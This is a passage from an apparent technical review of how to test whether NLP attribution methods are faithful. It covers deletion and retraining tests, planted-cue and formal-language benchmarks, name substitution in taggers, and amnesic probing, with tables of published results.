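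*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes a search for the ranking with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Even the simplest version of the search beat LIME on these measures and was more than ten times faster. Hase and colleagues also searched directly for explanations that do well on the two measures. If the measures define a good explanation, there is no reason to use anything but such a search. Anyone who hesitates to call the results perfectly faithful must think that faithfulness involves more than a good deletion score.

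The objection is much weaker when the test removes several features together. Suppose a tagger gives a location a probability of 0.90 when it has three tags, A, B and C. Tags A and B are interchangeable, so the probability falls by 0.40 only if both are missing. Removing C lowers it by 0.10.

| Method | Highest-scored pair | Loss after removing the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | C and either A or B | 0.10 |
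| Shapley values | A and B | 0.40 |
| Average of all three pairs | – | 0.20 |

Single removal gives A and B a score of zero, so it puts C first and does worse than a random ranking. Computing scores by removal therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will pass this test, so a pass is informative. Edin and colleagues suspect that such combinations occur in real models. On news topics, they had to keep 1,000 candidate orders in their search, instead of the usual five, to get stable results, perhaps because some words matter only when others are missing too.

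LIME and KernelSHAP already remove several features at a time, so joint removal is a less independent test of their scores. It would be more informative to test the scores with a different kind of removal, for example by computing them with case tags deleted and then testing them by replacing the tags with other cases. If the scores pass, that would suggest they do not merely reflect the tagger's response to incomplete analyses. Failure is harder to interpret, because the tagger may treat a noun without a case quite differently from a noun in another case, and the scores may still be correct for deletion.

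### Retraining without the features

Every test so far gives a trained model inputs that may be unlike its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") to avoid this. ROAR first computes attribution scores for all the training and test inputs. It then removes a fixed share of each input's features, starting with the highest-scored, trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each method and share. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing random features, the attribution method has found features that carry useful information.

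When accuracy does not fall, the test is inconclusive, because the removed features may be useless or other features may carry the same information. Hooker and colleagues point out that when features are completely redundant, accuracy may stay the same until all of them are gone.

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), Madsen, Meade and colleagues adapted the test to deal with redundancy. Their recursive version masks the highest-scoring words, such as the top tenth, and trains a new model. It then computes new scores from that model, masks the next tenth and continues until no words are left. Suppose a tagger relies on Case=Ine and ignores the letters "ssa", which carry the same information. Faithful scores would rank the letters low. Once Case=Ine is masked, the next tagger has to use the letters, so the new scores should rank them high and the next round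 should mask them. With the original scores, the letters might stay unmasked almost to the end.

Madsen and colleagues tested four attribution methods on eight datasets, with LSTM and RoBERTa models. Which methods did better than random masking depended on both the model and the task, so a good result on film reviews is weak evidence that a method will work for a Turkish tagger. In later work on models trained with masking, they used the same recursive procedure without retraining, because those models can already handle missing words.

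Retraining can also reward the wrong property. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test favours blurry attribution maps for images. This is probably because a model can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing patch. Tags could cause a similar problem. Deleting the top tags would lower the retrained model's accuracy more if the ranking put several linked tags first than if it correctly put the only tag the tagger uses first.

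The pattern of removals may reveal the correct label. If a method deletes the case tag from locations and the possessive tag from organisations, a new tagger can learn that a noun without a case tag is a location. Removing the same tag from every word in the corpus avoids this.

### The Finnish retraining test

Güngör and colleagues ran a retraining test of this simpler kind to check whether the tags that EXSEQREG ranks highest for Finnish locations carry more information about locations than other tags. They decided against building the ranks into a new tagger to improve it, because the scores describe only the tagger they come from.

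They called the two highest-ranked tags, Case=Ine (inessive) and Case=Gen (genitive), "related", and picked eight "unrelated" tags at random from those outside the top ten and bottom ten. For each of these ten tags, they removed it from every analysis in the data, trained a tagger and measured its performance on locations. They did this twice per tag and averaged the two runs.

If the ranking reflects importance, the taggers trained without a related tag should do worse. The table compares each of these taggers with the eight others. A negative number means that removing an unrelated tag left the tagger with a lower score.

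| Measure | Removed related tag | Range of the eight differences | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-measure | Case=Ine | −3.07 to −0.21 | −1.31 |
| F-measure | Case=Gen | −2.83 to 0.03 | −1.07 |
| Recall | Case=Ine | −5.44 to −0.39 | −2.73 |
| Recall | Case=Gen | −2.57 to 2.48 | 0.14 |
| Precision | Case=Ine | −1.83 to 2.86 | 0.31 |
| Precision | Case=Gen | −4.48 to 0.21 | −2.34 |

On average, removing a lower-ranked tag lowered F-measure by 1.31 points more than removing Case=Ine did, and by 1.07 points more than removing Case=Gen did. The tagger without Case=Ine had a higher F-measure than any of the eight taggers that each lacked an unrelated tag. Only precision for Case=Ine and recall for Case=Gen went in the expected direction. Güngör and colleagues state that the results contradict their expectation.

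### Possible explanations

Güngör and colleagues suggest that other tags made up for the missing ones. The unrelated tags are rarer than the related ones and occur with fewer other tags. The information in Case=Ine may therefore be easier to recover from other tags than the information in a rare tag.

The first half of this explanation is convincing, especially since the tagger also reads each word's letters and the inessive ending appears in the spelling. The second half is less convincing, because a rare tag affects few names. If a tag occurs in 1 per cent of the locations, removing it can directly lower recall by at most about one point, even if the tagger then misses all of those names. Redundancy can explain why removing Case=Ine did little harm, but it can't easily explain why removing rarer tags did more harm.

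Chance could explain the whole result. The sixteen comparisons of F-measure in the table involve only ten sets of taggers. The same eight sets appear in every row, so one good result for Case=Ine makes all eight of its differences negative. If only chance separated the taggers, the set without Case=Ine would still come first one time in ten.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the noise. The best and worst of the eight taggers that each lack one unrelated tag differ by 2.86 points of F-measure. If those eight tags are equally unimportant, this gap implies a standard deviation of about one point for the average of two runs. The differences of 1.31 and 1.07 for the two related tags are then only 1.2 and 1.0 standard errors from zero. Averaging them gives 1.19 points, or 1.5 standard errors, which would occur by chance more than one time in ten. The noise is smaller if some of the gap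 comes from real differences between the eight tags, as it may. Repeated runs of one unchanged tagger would measure the noise directly, but the article reports none.

It also gives no score for a tagger with all its tags, so readers can't tell whether removing any of them lowered the score. The label "unrelated" is doubtful because the 69 tags in the pool include the allative, another Finnish case of place and movement, which ranks 12th for locations.

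A third possibility is that the scores are unfaithful. The regression or the averaging could distort the ranking so that a tag comes first even though the tagger hardly uses it, and removing that tag would then do little harm. The result fits this explanation, but it would fit faithful scores nearly as well if the tag is redundant, so it gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

Retraining tests are limited in general because they measure new taggers, while the scores explain the original one. The original may have relied heavily on Case=Ine even if a tagger trained without the tag learned to use the letters "ssa" and did just as well. A large drop in performance after retraining would show that the tag carries information that other features lack, but not that the original tagger used that information.

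A better design would measure both the loss from deleting Case=Ine in the test sentences only, with the original tagger, and the loss after retraining without the tag. If the first is large and the second small, the original tagger depended on the tag in some way, although another cue can replace it. If both are small, the tagger could do without the tag even before retraining, and the tag's first place in the ranking needs another explanation. Removing all the Finnish cases of place together in both tests would show whether they had been substituting for one another. EXSEQREG already runs the original tagger without Case=Ine for every location that has the tag, so part of this comparison only requires averaging effects it already computes.

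## Tests in which the right answer is known

The Finnish retraining test was hard to interpret because nobody knew beforehand how much the tagger relied on Case=Ine. Some researchers avoid this problem by arranging the data so that they know which feature a model has to use. They then check whether an attribution method gives that feature the highest score.

"The right answer" can mean the features that determine the correct label in the data or the features that influence the model's prediction, a distinction made in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026). Testing faithfulness requires knowing what influences the prediction, but researchers usually control only the data. They therefore also need evidence that the model learned what they put in the data.

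### Subject-verb agreement

English verbs agree in number with their subjects, so a reader who has seen "the children with the telescope" can predict that the next verb will be "are" and not "is". Poerner and colleagues trained networks on English Wikipedia sentences to predict from all the words before a verb whether the verb is singular or plural. An earlier LSTM had done this with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Their four architectures were an LSTM, a GRU (a related network with a simpler memory), and "quasi-recurrent" versions of both, the QLSTM and QGRU, which rely largely on convolution.

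The test looks only at $t^*$, the word with the highest score for the predicted number. It has two measures:

$$\text{hit}_{\text{target}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t^* \text{ is the subject}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{hit}_{\text{feat}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t^* \text{ is a noun with the predicted number}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In "the link provided by the editor above", followed by "encourages", a top score on the subject, "link", counts as a hit on both measures, while a top score on "editor" counts only on the second. The first measure applies only to correct predictions, because if a network predicts a plural verb after a singular subject, something other than the subject's number must be responsible. The second measure also applies to wrong predictions.

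The table gives the percentage of hits, from the lowest to the highest of the four architectures.

| Method | Subject, correct predictions | Noun with predicted number, correct predictions | Noun with predicted number, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 86–91 | 91–95 | 52–63 |
| DeepLIFT | 85–91 | 90–95 | 52–63 |
| Cell decomposition (traces what each word leaves in the memory) | 84–90 | 90–96 | 52–63 |
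| Replacing one word with zeros | 85–91 | 88–94 | 44–50 |
| Integrated gradients | 78–90 | 83–94 | 46–54 |
| Deleting one word | 79–81 | 84–87 | 43–45 |
| Gradient times input | 56–81 | 59–85 | 34–46 |
| LIMSSE | 62–67 | 74–82 | 52–55 |
| Length of the gradient | 19–63 | 22–73 | 9–19 |
| Always the last word | 66–67 | 76–77 | 21–27 |
| Random word | 27 | 33 | 12–13 |

LIMSSE found the subject no more often than a rule that always picks the word just before the verb. Its regression uses pieces of at most six words, so it cannot connect a verb with a subject further away. The length of the gradient, which does not show whether a word counts for or against the prediction, sometimes did worse than chance.

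The last-word rule also shows that about two thirds of the sentences are easy, because the subject comes directly before the verb. A method that finds the subject in 90 per cent of all sentences must therefore find it in at least 70 per cent of the harder ones, but a method that finds it in only 67 per cent may have missed it in all of the harder ones.

In a second test, Poerner and colleagues joined ten sentences from different documents and counted a hit when the top-scored word came from a document with the predicted label. LIMSSE was usually the best method. In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) built similar mixtures, half from the class to be explained and half from other classes, and found integrated gradients best overall. Both tests assume that the evidence for a class lies in the sentences from that class, but a positive film review can contain a negative sentence.

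### Whether the prediction came from the subject

A network can predict the right verb for the wrong reason. In "the link provided by the editor above", both nouns are singular, so a network that relied on "editor" would also be correct. In "few if any events in history", "few" is already a good sign of a plural verb. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge such cases but argue that the test is still suitable for comparing methods. That is reasonable if the cases affect all methods equally. However, if a network uses "few", a faithful method is marked wrong while one that always favours nouns is marked right.

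Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, ran a similar test on larger networks that predict the next word. They divided the nouns before the verb into cues, which match the correct verb in grammatical number, and attractors, which don't. To pass the test, the highest-scored cue had to outrank the highest-scored attractor when the model chose the correct number, and rank below it when the model chose the wrong one.

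A model can predict a word for several reasons. After "At the polling station people", "people" makes a plural verb likely, and "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than "sing". Ding and Koehn therefore replaced each model's last layer with one that predicts only singular or plural. They tested sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of annotated English text, and difficult constructed sentences such as "the consultant that loves the parents". SmoothGrad, one of the methods, averages gradients over several noisy copies of the input. The table shows the percentage of sentences that passed, first for the Treebank and then for the constructed sentences.

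| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 45.2 / 30.4 | 78.0 / 95.0 | 81.6 / 88.8 |
| Quasi-recurrent network | 46.3 / 51.1 | 57.5 / 70.7 | 69.7 / 79.7 |
| Transformer | 55.1 / 72.3 | 84.2 / 89.5 | 73.4 / 84.9 |

Small changes to a model could affect the results more than the choice of method. When Ding and Koehn trained a version of the quasi-recurrent network with three layers instead of four, integrated gradients passed on 98 per cent of the constructed sentences, up from 80 per cent.

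The three original models chose the correct number on those sentences only 56 to 60 per cent of the time, so they can't have followed the subject consistently. Ding and Koehn describe the comparison of cues and attractors as a test of plausibility, because it relies on human intuition about what the model should use. One of their examples begins "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". A smaller transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave their highest score to "recovery" instead of the subject, "fact".

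The model may have used "recovery", or the three methods, all based on gradients, may share an error. Changing "recovery" to "recoveries", and separately "fact" to "facts", would show which noun can reverse the prediction. An agreement test could change each noun this way in every sentence and keep only the sentences in which the subject is the only noun whose change reverses the prediction. The right answer would then come from the model's behaviour instead of grammar.

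### Planted cues

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, gave models a known reason for their predictions by adding synthetic examples to the data. They trained an LSTM and the transformer BERT to classify film reviews and online comments. They made each synthetic example by inserting invented words at random positions in a random text and replacing the text's label with the one that the invented words prescribe. These examples made each dataset 20 per cent larger.

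The researchers planted three types of cue. In the simplest, one invented word indicates one label and another indicates the opposite label. In the second, these words determine the label only if a particular third word also appears. In the third, both indicator words appear and their order determines the label. For the two types that need a pair of words, they also inserted single words from the pair into ordinary texts without changing the label, so a single planted word did not always go with a planted label.

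Two checks show that the models rely on the cues. Models trained with a cue labelled at least 99.7 per cent of new synthetic texts correctly. Models trained only on the original data got 50 per cent, which is chance, so the rest of the text did not help. Training with a cue lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points. Sarpong and Commey value this protocol because it controls what the model relies on, which human highlights alone cannot do.

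For the second type of cue, the checks don't show that the model uses the required third word. Every synthetic test text contains that word, so a model that ignored it would still get every label right. The single words in the training data make such a model less likely but don't rule it out. Researchers could test for it with texts that contain the indicator without the third word, where the planted label should no longer apply.

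Bastings and colleagues took as many of each method's highest-scored words as they had planted, and scored the method by precision, the percentage of those words that were planted. These are the results for short film reviews.

| Method | LSTM: one word / word with context / order | BERT: one word / word with context / order |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 95 / 50 / 51 | 99 / 99 / 100 |
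| Gradient times input | 100 / 76 / 92 | 29 / 58 / 31 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 100 / 72 / 83 | 29 / 58 / 31 |
| Integrated gradients, neutral symbol as baseline | 100 / 87 / 71 | 71 / 58 / 71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 100 / 84 / 85 | 98 / 88 / 77 |

The length of the gradient, the weakest method in the agreement test, was the best for BERT. For the LSTM, several methods found single words perfectly but missed some of the words in two-word cues. Technical settings also had large effects. On longer film reviews with one planted word, integrated gradients for the same trained BERT model had a precision of 99 per cent with the mask symbol as the baseline, 59 per cent with zeros and 28 per cent with the symbol used to pad short texts.

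Averaging the entries of the gradient, instead of measuring its length, reduced BERT's precision for single words to about 40 per cent. Bastings and colleagues blame averaging for the poor results in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), where attribution scores located single planted words only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. In that paper's small user study, practitioners looking for a planted cue did best with a method that highlights words in the training examples behind a prediction.

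Bastings and colleagues report results from only one training run per model, and their cues are stronger than most natural ones. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted weaker and more realistic cues. They put one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify the reviews. The names appeared in only 0.3 per cent of the training reviews.

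Swapping names in new reviews confirmed that the model relied on the names. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84 to 54 per cent when they contained the name associated with negative reviews. The opposite swap reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 70 to 33 per cent. When 1 per cent of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review with the misleading name. Accuracy still fell by 4 points with rarer names that each appeared with the "wrong" label one time in five.

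The right score is less clear for a cue of intermediate strength. The name affects some reviews more than others, so it shouldn't always have the highest score. A fair test would compare its score in each review with the effect of swapping the name in that review.

### Data without signal

The reverse test uses data in which no feature predicts the label. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, generated sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks and labelled them at random. They trained BERT and ModernBERT on three such datasets with ten random seeds each. If the scores reflect only what the models learn from the data, the top score should fall equally often on every position and every kind of word.

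They measured departures from this pattern with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which shows how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1. The figures below are averages over the three datasets.

| Method | Preference for positions, BERT / ModernBERT | Preference for words, BERT / ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.45 / 0.32 | 0.15 / 0.29 |
| Gradient times input | 0.28 / 0.17 | 0.08 / 0.18 |
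| Integrated gradients | 0.16 / 0.09 | 0.04 / 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.26 / 0.18 | 0.12 / 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.21 / 0.07 | 0.09 / 0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.10 / 0.10 |

Plain gradients were the most strongly biased. On sequences of full stops and commas, they were strongly biased towards the first position for ModernBERT. Integrated gradients selected positions more evenly but selected full stops more often than commas.

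These preferences don't prove that the scores are wrong. The models performed at chance level, as expected on random labels (F1 between 0.33 and 0.55), but their outputs may still depend on the first position because of pretraining or the random seed. Kamp and colleagues point out that a preference shared by all methods could come from the model. They attribute part of the effect to the methods because different methods had different preferences on the same models.

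The models' predictions also hardly changed when the researchers removed the highest-scored word. The methods were therefore ranking very small effects, and some feature always ranks first, even when none matters. This is a reason to report the size of scores as well as their rank.

Kamp and colleagues repeated the test with models that had learned their task well (F1 above 0.98). The models had to recognise texts about causes, each containing three causal sentences. The researchers presented the sentences in all six orders, so without position bias the top score should fall on each position equally often. With BERT, the scores were slightly biased towards the last sentence. ModernBERT's scores were mostly more even, although SHAP showed a clearer bias on the causal texts (0.11) than LIME (0.01).

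### Formal languages

Planted words usually have an effect on their own, but some rules depend entirely on a combination. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In one, a string is valid if its first two symbols are identical. Knowing the first symbol doesn't help us tell whether a string is valid unless we also know the second.

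A single score per symbol cannot express this, so they tested methods that score pairs. For two features, a standard measure of interaction is

$$I_{12} = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{only } 1) - f(\text{only } 2) + f(\text{neither}).$$

This number distinguishes the three small taggers that have identical Shapley values. It is −0.8 when either cue is enough, 0 when the cues' effects add, and 0.8 when both cues are necessary. For longer inputs, the Shapley interaction index averages the same comparison over different sets of the other features.

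The researchers trained small LSTMs to distinguish valid strings from strings with one changed symbol, until the networks made no errors on the training or test data. A second language consisted of correctly nested round and square brackets, where each opening bracket should interact most strongly with its matching closing bracket. The table shows how high the methods ranked the correct pair. A score of 1 means the correct pair always ranked first, and 0.5 is about chance. The columns differ in what replaced a removed symbol.

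| Method | Identical symbols: zeros | Identical symbols: symbols from valid strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: the other bracket type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both symbols | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians (integrated gradients applied twice) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Archipelago (groups interacting features) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

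Changing only the replacement could take the same method from near chance to perfect. Switching bracket type works well because it uses the matching rule. Partners still match if both change from round to square, but not if only one does. For a tagger, the comparable operation would be to swap one case for another instead of deleting it.

Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network that makes no errors must have learned the grammar. On the brackets, however, a network that only counted them would also make no errors, because changing a single bracket always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type. The perfect results in the last column are better evidence that the network learned the grammar, because a network that only counted would treat a bracket's partner like any other closing bracket of that type.

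The results did not carry over to a natural task, in which the transformer RoBERTa judged whether English sentences were grammatical. Here the researchers expected each word to interact with the word it depends on grammatically. Replacement with zeros had done poorly on brackets but gave some of the best results on this task (0.70 to 0.75 for three of the four methods). The methods may work differently on natural sentences, or RoBERTa may use grammatical structure less than the researchers expected.

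### A planted tag for a morphological tagger

No published study appears to have planted a morphological tag in a tagger's data and then checked the tag's attribution score. Jain, Wallace and colleagues (2022) came closest in *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models*. They inserted an artificial word before entities in an English corpus, and their tagger, a transformer with a CRF, learned to label whatever followed that word as a person. One method for tracing these labels back to the altered training data always led to a token next to the artificial word, while another, which scores whole training sentences, found an altered sentence only 26.3 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that a tagger can learn a planted cue, but it does not test scores for input features.

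The following design, which is a proposal, adapts the planted-word protocol to the joint Finnish tagger.

1. Invent two tags, Cue=A and Cue=B. Copy some training sentences that contain a location or an organisation. For each copy, toss a coin to choose a tag and add it to every candidate analysis of the words in the name. Label the name as a location for Cue=A and as an organisation for Cue=B, whatever it was before.
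2. Train several taggers with different random seeds on the original sentences and the copies together. Check that they still do well on ordinary test sentences.
3. Confirm reliance on new sentences prepared in the same way. Swapping Cue=A and Cue=B should change the type of nearly every name, and deleting the cue should bring back the tagger's usual label.
4. Compute the attribution scores for the sentences in which the swap worked. Cue=A should support locations and count against organisations, and Cue=B the reverse.
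5. Add a third tag, Cue=C, at random to names with and without the other cues. Its scores should stay close to zero.

Because of the coin toss, the name itself does not reveal whether a copy is labelled location or organisation. Adding the tag to every candidate analysis means that it reaches the entity layers whichever analysis the tagger selects. The training data contain names with Cue=A, with Cue=B and with neither, so the swap and the deletion both produce kinds of input that the tagger was trained on.

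Sentences in which the cue contradicts the name are the most informative. If "Kiinassa" ("in China") has Cue=A, deleting the cue may change nothing, because the tagger would label the word a location anyway. With Cue=B, the tagger should label it an organisation, and deleting the cue should change the label to location.

The scores of the other tags matter too, because a method can score the cue correctly and those tags wrongly. If only the cue affects the label, EXSEQREG's published equation gives the cue the right rank and sign, but because the equation has no intercept, it also gives negative scores to tags that have no effect. Checking Cue=C would reveal this error.

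We can use the same tagger to test how averaging over a corpus affects the rankings. We would compute them for test sets in which 1, 5 and 20 per cent of the names have a cue. The tagger's reliance on the cue is the same in all three, so if the cue's rank rises with its frequency, the averaging causes the rise.

In a harder version, a real tag carries the same information. The copies with Cue=A also get Case=Ine (inessive), and those with Cue=B get Case=Gen (genitive), regardless of how the word ends. The tagger can now learn to use the cue, the case tag or both, so we have to find out which by deleting them separately and together. For a name with Cue=A and Case=Ine, the probability of a location might look like this:

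| What the tagger learned | Both tags | Without the cue | Without the case tag | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cue alone | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The case tag alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Taggers trained with different seeds may fall in different rows. If they do, faithful scores should also differ between them, whereas a method that mostly reflects the corpus would give every tagger the same feature ranking. This version of the test is less reliable than the first, because deleting the case tag may again give the tagger an unfamiliar input.

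Natural tags are usually weaker signals than a planted tag that is always right. To imitate them more closely, we could make the planted tag indicate the wrong type one time in five and compare its score in each sentence with the effect of swapping it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* used 100 pairs of texts that differed by one edit, and measured how often SHAP ranked the internal features affected by the edit above unaffected ones. The rate was 79 per cent when the edit inserted something but only 52 per cent, close to chance, when it removed something, which suggests testing additions and removals separately. The edits moved the model's output in the expected direction in only 70 and 77 per cent of the pairs, so we should also check the effect of a planted tag in each sentence.

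## Evidence of feature use that does not depend on attribution scores

A planted tag shows how well an attribution method scores that tag, but people usually want to know about natural features, such as a name or a case ending. We can study these without an attribution method by swapping parts of the sentence or changing the vectors inside the network, and then check the scores against the results.

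### Names and contexts

In "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917", a tagger could recognise a person from the name or from the verb, since only people abdicate. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, tested each kind of evidence separately by training some taggers that received only the word to be labelled and others that received only the words around it. The table shows F1 on two collections of English news, CoNLL2003 and MUC-6, and on Wikipedia text labelled by the CoNLL2003 taggers.

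| Tagger | CoNLL2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with a CRF, word and context | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| Lookup table of each word's usual label | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| Word vector alone | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| LSTM with a CRF, context alone | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| BERT, word and context | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |
| BERT, word alone | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, context alone | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |

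The context-only LSTM did worse than the lookup table on all three collections. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that taggers mostly learn the words themselves. But, as in a retraining test, the F1 of a tagger trained on words alone measures how informative the words are, not how much the full tagger relies on them.

The last row comes from the full BERT tagger, with each word in turn replaced by a symbol that never appeared in fine-tuning. On Wikipedia, replacing the words left recall almost unchanged (75.1 before, 76.2 after) but cut precision from 75.4 to 39.7. The tagger labelled many ordinary words as names, perhaps because it treats an unfamiliar symbol like a rare name. If so, the figure is weak evidence about its use of context.

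Relying on names may also be sensible. The researchers took 200 words that the context-only LSTM had labelled wrongly and showed people the sentences with those words blanked out. A majority of annotators chose the right label in only 23.5 per cent of cases and agreed on a wrong label in 55.5 per cent. There was no majority in the rest.

### New names in the same sentences

A more direct test is to change the names without retraining the tagger. In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) replaced every personal name in the CoNLL2003 test data with the same new name and ran the taggers again. They repeated this with 20 typical names from each of the 15 most populous countries. The table gives the average percentage of words in personal names that each tagger found.

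| Names | LSTM with word vectors | LSTM with word vectors and letters | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Common American | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Indian | 99.5 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| Ethiopian | 96.8 | 98.6 | 90.6 |
| Indonesian | 84.6 | 91.0 | 85.8 |
| Vietnamese | 78.2 | 78.5 | 84.2 |

Only the names changed in each sentence, so the differences must come from them. A tagger that recognised people only by their context would have had the same recall in every row. Scores varied even more between individual names. With "Trinity Washington", whose parts are also a common noun and a place name, the word-based LSTM's F1 for persons fell to 37.8.

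In a second version, the researchers also replaced places and organisations, substituting newspapers for newspapers and banks for banks. The word-based LSTM's overall F1 fell from 91.2 to 80.7 with Indian names and to 73.6 with Vietnamese ones. It labelled the Indian newspaper Hari Bhoomi as a person even though the words before it were "the Italian newspaper".

These results are good evidence that the taggers use the names, but they don't show what the taggers get from the context. The word-based LSTM still found 78 per cent of the words in Vietnamese names, and it may have recognised many of them from their word vectors. To find out, we could put a name in a context that suits another type, as in "Ankara abdicated the throne", and check whether the label matches the name or the context.

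This would also test any attribution method that scores the whole sentence. If the label changes with the name but not with the verb, the name should have the higher score. EXSEQREG scores only the tags inside a name, so a more useful substitution for that method replaces the root and keeps the case. For example, "Moda'da" ("in Moda") could become "İzmir'de" ("in Izmir"). The ending changes from "-da" to "-de" to match the vowels of the name, but the tag Loc stays the same. If the tagger relies mainly on the locative, it should give little-known place names in the same slot the same label.

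### What a probe can and cannot tell us

Substitution works only for features that we can replace in the text. To study a property that BERT never receives as an input, such as part of speech, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from the network's internal vectors while the network stays fixed.

A successful probe shows that the vectors encode the property, but the network's later layers may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore also erase the information and measure how the network's behaviour changes.

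Their erasing procedure trains a linear probe with a weight vector $\theta$ and removes from every internal vector $r$ the part that lies along $\theta$:

$$r' = r - \frac{\theta \cdot r}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

For example, if $\theta = (3, 4)$ and $r = (2, 1)$, their dot product is 10 and the squared length of $\theta$ is 25, so $r' = r - \frac{10}{25}\theta = (0.8, -0.6)$. Its dot product with $\theta$ is 0, as it is for every projected vector, so this probe can no longer distinguish the vectors. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the procedure repeats until new probes are hardly more accurate than always guessing the most common label. If a property has several labels, the probe has one weight vector for each, and every round removes all of those directions.

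Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, then had the model predict a hidden word from its context. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Words right before | Words right, random directions removed | Words right, property erased |
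|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 71.2 (11.4) | 820 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 78.3 (13.2) | 675 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 84.4 (31.8) | 240 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Entity label | 90.7 (86.1) | 95 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 (59.3) | 35 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 (58.5) | 52 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

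The probe for the start of a phrase beat simple guessing by 26 points, but erasing this information lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by less than one point. Erasing entity labels lowered it by 9 points, although the probe for them beat guessing by only 5. Probe accuracy was therefore a poor guide to what BERT used at this layer. In a parallel experiment in which BERT could see the word, erasing phrase boundaries slightly improved its predictions.

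Erasing part-of-speech information had the effects we would expect if BERT uses it to choose the right kind of word. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 per cent, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 per cent. In some sentences, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say".

### Grammatical number

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose a task that a model cannot solve without information about grammatical number. BERT had to choose between forms such as "goes" and "go" in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies". The researchers erased number information from either the subject's vector or the vector at the hidden verb's position.

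Both erasures made BERT worse at the task, but only when the probes had found the erased directions in the same kind of word, nouns for the subject and verbs for the verb. Swapping the two sets of directions did no harm, so BERT stores number differently in nouns and verbs. A single probe trained on both could read number almost perfectly from either, but erasing the directions it found had little effect at the verb. Even a nearly perfect probe may therefore pick up a version of the information that the model doesn't use at that position.

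The effect of erasure also depends on the layer. Erasing number from the subject hurt performance only up to the eighth layer, and erasing it at the verb did so only after the ninth. By the later layers, the information has already moved from the subject to the verb, mostly through other words. When the researchers blocked the verb from attending to the subject, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent, but when they blocked every word from attending to the subject, it fell by up to 40 per cent. An experimenter who erases the right information in the wrong layer would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

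### Removing too much or too little

Erasure can destroy information other than its target. In an extreme case from the table, removing 820 directions for grammatical relations left almost nothing of a BERT vector, which contains only 768 numbers. Removing random directions did just as much damage, and Elazar and colleagues do not treat such a result as evidence of use. For the 12 parts of speech, random removal lowered performance by only about 2 points, while the targeted erasure lowered it by almost 24, so general damage cannot explain the drop.

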